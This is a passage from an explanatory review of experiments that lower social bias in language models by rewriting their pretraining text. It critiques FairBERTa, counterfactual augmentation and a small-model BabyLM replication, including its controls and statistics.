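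| Size | Winogender: masked | Winogender: autoregressive | MNLI: masked | MNLI: autoregressive | TriviaQA: masked | TriviaQA: autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 57.5 ± 1.8 | 54.7 ± 1.9 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| 400M | 70.3 ± 1.7 | 55.3 ± 1.9 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| 1B | 68.2 ± 1.7 | 56.7 ± 1.8 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 7.6 | 29.3 |

Masked models are better at classifying sentences, and autoregressive models are much better at recalling facts without supporting text. FairBERTa's GLUE scores cover only sentence classification, and any loss of factual knowledge would matter more in an autoregressive model. A test like TriviaQA might detect such a loss, but neither Biderman and colleagues nor Nadkarni and colleagues report results from such a test after changing the pronouns.

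The Winogender column also suggests that bias tests can miss bias in small autoregressive models. Guessing gives 50%, and even the largest autoregressive model reached only 56.7%, so the test could detect little bias in these models, whatever stereotypes they have learned. The same may be true of the smaller Pythia models on WinoBias, which would help explain why the intervention affected them less.

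Weller and colleagues published the order of their training text and more than 200 checkpoints per model. Other researchers could use these to rerun the end of training for a matched pair of models, using the same altered pronouns for both, and test whether the effect differs between them.

### What one developer of large models recommends

Developers could also perturb text at full scale themselves. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases its own language models, discusses the idea in its documentation. In one group of datasets, NVIDIA found that 64% to 99% of samples, depending on the source, do not explicitly mention age, gender or ethnicity. In the samples from two document collections that do mention these traits, "male" is more common than "female", and "White" makes up 43% to 44% of all mentions of ethnicity. NVIDIA reports similar imbalances in web pages and news. These figures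 come from 3,000 samples per dataset.

NVIDIA recommends that developers consider bias audits, fine-tuning on balanced data and counterfactual data augmentation as possible remedies for the imbalance. This advice does not mean that NVIDIA rewrote its own pretraining text. The documents searched were all NVIDIA's, so they do not show what other companies do.

Language models now train on far more text than FairBERTa did. According to NVIDIA (2026), its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, FairBERTa's 160GB comes to about 40 billion tokens, or one five-hundredth as many. Swapping words from a list would still take little compute for 20 trillion tokens, but running a neural perturber over all of them would take a lot. Models have also grown. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) released in June, has 550 billion parameters,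 nearly 80 times as many as the larger OLMo 2 model in the pronoun experiments.

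## A low-cost replication with small models, 2026

Pretraining the larger FairBERTa took roughly 18,000 GPU-hours, which made repeat runs and controls impractical. In January 2026, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment with small models that take about 30 GPU-hours each. They report that perturbed text again lowered bias and slightly raised performance.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

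The replication used BabyLMs, models built for the yearly BabyLM Challenge. Entrants may pretrain on at most 100 million words, a limit based on how many words children hear (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). The text includes transcribed speech to children, children's books, film subtitles and Wikipedia.

The replication uses LTG-BERT, a revised BERT that Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*. It handles a word's position separately from its content and has extra components that keep training stable. Samuel and colleagues pretrained it on 100 million words of British English, and it outperformed the original BERT, which was trained on about 30 times as much text.

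Training a model on less text can still take a lot of compute if the model goes through that text many times. The strongest BabyLM version of LTG-BERT went through its text 1,500 times and took about as many GPU-hours as BERT, which needs more than 500 on current hardware. Trhlik and colleagues therefore chose LTG-Baseline, a version that the challenge's organisers released for entrants to beat. It goes through the text only 20 times, in about 140,000 steps. The whole study used about 700 GPU-hours, little more than training BERT once.

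### BLiMP and EWoK

Evaluating one model on GLUE took two to three hours on the researchers' hardware, which was too long for the many checkpoints they wanted to test. They instead used three quicker tests that need no fine-tuning and averaged the scores into one measure of performance.

**BLiMP**, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), tests grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. The second test, a supplement to BLiMP, covers dialogue and questions.

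**EWoK**, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests whether a model can match a statement to a situation. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, give this example:

- Context C₁: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- Context C₂: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- Target T₁: The piano is right of Ali.
- Target T₂: The piano is left of Ali.

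A model that understands turning should satisfy

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Random guessing would again score 50%. Each target is right in one context and wrong in the other, so favoring the more common sentence does not improve a model's score.

LTG-Baseline is weak on all three benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues report scores of 69.2 on BLiMP, 66.5 on the supplement and 51.9 on EWoK. The BLiMP score is about what Warstadt and colleagues got from a recurrent network (69.8), and well below GPT-2 (81.5) and individual people (88.6). The comparison is inexact because Mueller and colleagues left out items with rare words. The EWoK score is close to chance. Since the model has almost no world knowledge to lose, a third of the performance score could hardly reflect the kind of damage that perturbation seems most likely to cause.

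BLiMP scores could also understate the grammatical ability of models trained on perturbed text. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some items rely on stereotyped pairings of names and genders. A model that has learned to accept either pronoun after a name would lose points on such items without being worse at grammar.

### Can LTG-Baseline stand in for BERT?

Trhlik and colleagues first compared the BabyLM text with a reconstruction of BERT's pretraining text. Words for men are more common than words for women in both, but the gap is wider in the BabyLM text (2.07% and 1.03% of the text) than in the BERT text (1.83% and 1.30%). Words for racial groups are rarer in the BabyLM text, so changing them can have less effect.

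They then applied debiasing methods to finished models and checked whether LTG-Baseline responded as BERT did. There were six methods, two of them in separate versions for gender and race, which makes eight treatments. For each one they recorded the change in performance and the change in bias, and they compared the models with canonical correlation analysis. This method chooses the weights a, b, c and d that make the following two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

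a × (BERT's performance change) + b × (BERT's bias change)

c × (LTG-Baseline's performance change) + d × (LTG-Baseline's bias change)

The result was 0.981 for LTG-Baseline and 0.796 for the heavily trained LTG-BERT. Trhlik and colleagues call the first figure near-perfect alignment.

That overstates it, because a method that fits its weights to the data will find a high correlation in almost any small sample. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated data in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*. In an extreme case from psychiatry, *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* reports correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 that fell to about zero on new data. That paper cites textbooks that recommend 10 to 42 cases per variable, whereas eight treatments and four variables give two cases per variable.

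If the two models' responses were unrelated and the changes followed a normal distribution, eight treatments would still produce a correlation of about 0.7 on average. A value of 0.981 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so some real similarity is likely. A value of at least 0.796, the figure for LTG-BERT, would occur nearly 30% of the time, so it is not evidence of similarity. Even the 0.981 could depend heavily on one treatment. Training with an explicit penalty for bias caused the largest drops in both bias and performance, and a single extreme point can create a high correlation by itself.

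More importantly, all eight treatments act on models that have already finished pretraining, so none changes the pretraining text. LTG-Baseline and BERT respond alike to these treatments, which is a reason to hope that they also respond alike to altered pretraining text, but nobody has checked this by pretraining BERT on the same altered text.

### Swapped sentences against duplicated ones

For the pretraining experiments, Trhlik and colleagues kept the model design fixed and changed only the text. They averaged CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores to measure bias, and tracked this average and performance during training. In the run on the original text, bias rose early and then levelled off, while performance improved more gradually.

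They first tested CDA, which enlarged the text by about 59% by adding gender-swapped sentences. As a control, they trained another model on the original text plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences, with nothing swapped. They compared all models after 140,000 training steps, by which point a model had gone through the enlarged text about 12.6 times, compared with 20 times for the original text.

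| Training text | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original plus gender-swapped copies (CDA) | Clearly lower than baseline | Slower at first, near baseline by the end |
| Original plus random duplicates | Slightly lower than baseline | The same drop as with CDA |

This control is the most useful part of the study because it separates the effects of swapping and repetition, which Webster and colleagues' comparison with the public BERT could not do. Most of the fall in bias came from the swapping. The drop in performance came from enlarging the text, since adding duplicates lowered it just as much.

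One likely reason is that the duplicated sentences crowd out others, so the model trains on less varied text in the same number of steps. The learning rate may also have contributed. Standard training scripts lower it steadily until the last planned pass through the text. If the researchers planned 20 passes in every run, the models with enlarged text still had a high learning rate at step 140,000. Either way, a developer could avoid this problem by replacing sentences instead of adding them.

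Trhlik and colleagues repeated the CDA run with four random seeds and found only minor variation in both curves. This is reassuring because Mueller and colleagues had found LTG-BERT relatively unstable to train, and its scores varied more between competition entries than those of any other design. But four seeds are too few to measure the variation precisely, and Trhlik and colleagues report no repeats of the baseline or the control.

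### Perturbed text

Trhlik and colleagues then rewrote the BabyLM text with the perturber that Qian and colleagues had released. The original list of target words was not available, so they extracted a noisier one from the perturber's training data.

The replication changed only references to gender and race. Of the text chunks, 27.9% were changed to refer to non-binary people, 26.8% to women and 24.2% to men. Each of the six racial groups was the target in only about 1% of chunks, so the replication mainly tests the effect of changing gender.

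The perturbed text lowered bias more than CDA did, and performance ended slightly above the baseline. Trhlik and colleagues attribute the larger fall in bias to more varied wording and to the inclusion of race. The wording seems the more plausible explanation, since race was changed so rarely. Perturbation also differs from CDA in replacing the original sentences rather than keeping them, and in introducing non-binary people rather than only swapping men and women.

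The researchers suggest that performance rose because the perturber improved the word order of badly written sentences. Transcribed speech and subtitles contain many such sentences, and BLiMP tests grammar, so training on corrected text would raise scores. If they are right, the gain was a side effect of rewriting, and the demographic changes themselves could even have lowered performance slightly.

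As with FairBERTa, a control trained on tidied text with the original demographics could have settled this. Trhlik and colleagues ran controls for CDA and for toxic text, but none for perturbation. They also report no second seed for the perturbed model. The CDA runs varied little, so chance is less likely to explain the whole fall in bias, but the slight gain in performance might disappear with another seed.

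### Removing toxic sentences

Deleting toxic text also lowered the bias score, as changing demographic words had. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the BabyLM sentences as toxic or hateful, and deleting them reduced bias substantially but hurt performance slightly. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself evidently contributed to the bias.

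The researchers also had Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, rewrite the toxic sentences in inoffensive language. Performance rose slightly, as it did with the perturber, but bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suspect the rewriting added some of Llama's own style and biases to the text. The same could happen with any neural rewriter, including the perturber.

### How much of FairBERTa's result this repeats

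Trhlik and colleagues write that they "closely reproduce" the trends of the original study with about one eight-hundredth of the GPU-hours. The two experiments used the same perturber and general approach but measured different things.

| | Qian and colleagues | Trhlik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 16GB and 160GB | About 100 million words |
| Attributes changed | Gender, race, age | Gender, race |
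| Bias tests | HolisticBias, WEAT/SEAT, CrowS-Pairs | CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, averaged |
| Performance tests | Six GLUE tasks, after fine-tuning | BLiMP, its supplement and EWoK, without fine-tuning |
| Bias after fine-tuning | Fairscore | Not tested |
| Reported runs on perturbed text | One per main corpus size | One |

The studies share only one bias test, CrowS-Pairs, on which FairBERTa's results were most mixed. FairBERTa's improvements on HolisticBias and WEAT/SEAT made the strongest case for it, but Trhlik and colleagues did not use those tests. Their study therefore adds evidence from StereoSet but does not check whether those improvements recur.

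Averaging the two tests can also hide bias. Both have a neutral value of 50, so a model that scores 45 on one and 55 on the other gets a perfect average despite being biased on both. The average also mixes gender with race, religion and other categories, so it cannot show whether perturbation again helped more with gender than with race. Both tests also contain faulty items.

The replication supports the claim about performance less strongly than the claim about bias. Qian and colleagues said that perturbed pretraining does not hurt downstream tasks, but Trhlik and colleagues tested none. A model can keep its grammatical ability and still get worse at judging entailment or answering questions. Trhlik and colleagues explain that BabyLMs understand too little for more advanced tests of bias in applications, and they recommend the models only for finding promising methods to confirm on larger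 ones. They also say that masked models cannot replace autoregressive ones in this research.

### Bias rises with performance

Before choosing LTG-Baseline, the researchers compared performance and bias across public models. Models that performed better tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.833 among nine BabyLMs and 0.753 among 16 standard models. With so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.38 to 0.96 and 0.41 to 0.91, but both exclude zero. Several of the standard models were trained on specialised text, such as patents and legal documents, and may have learned less about the everyday situations in the bias tests.

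A plausible reason for the link is that a model must learn what words mean before its outputs can favor a stereotype. Trhlik and colleagues note that some BabyLMs have too little word knowledge to display biases. That would also explain why damaging a model can lower its bias score.

Damage to the models does not explain their lower bias. The random duplicates hurt performance as much as CDA did but barely reduced bias, and the perturbed model performed slightly better than the baseline. The link between performance and bias matters more for predicting results at larger scale. LTG-Baseline is a weak model with fewer stereotypes to remove than a strong one, so reducing its bias with no apparent loss of performance does not guarantee the same result in a model that has learned much more from its text. FairBERTa's results give some reason for caution, since its improvement on HolisticBias for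 gender was much smaller with the larger corpus.
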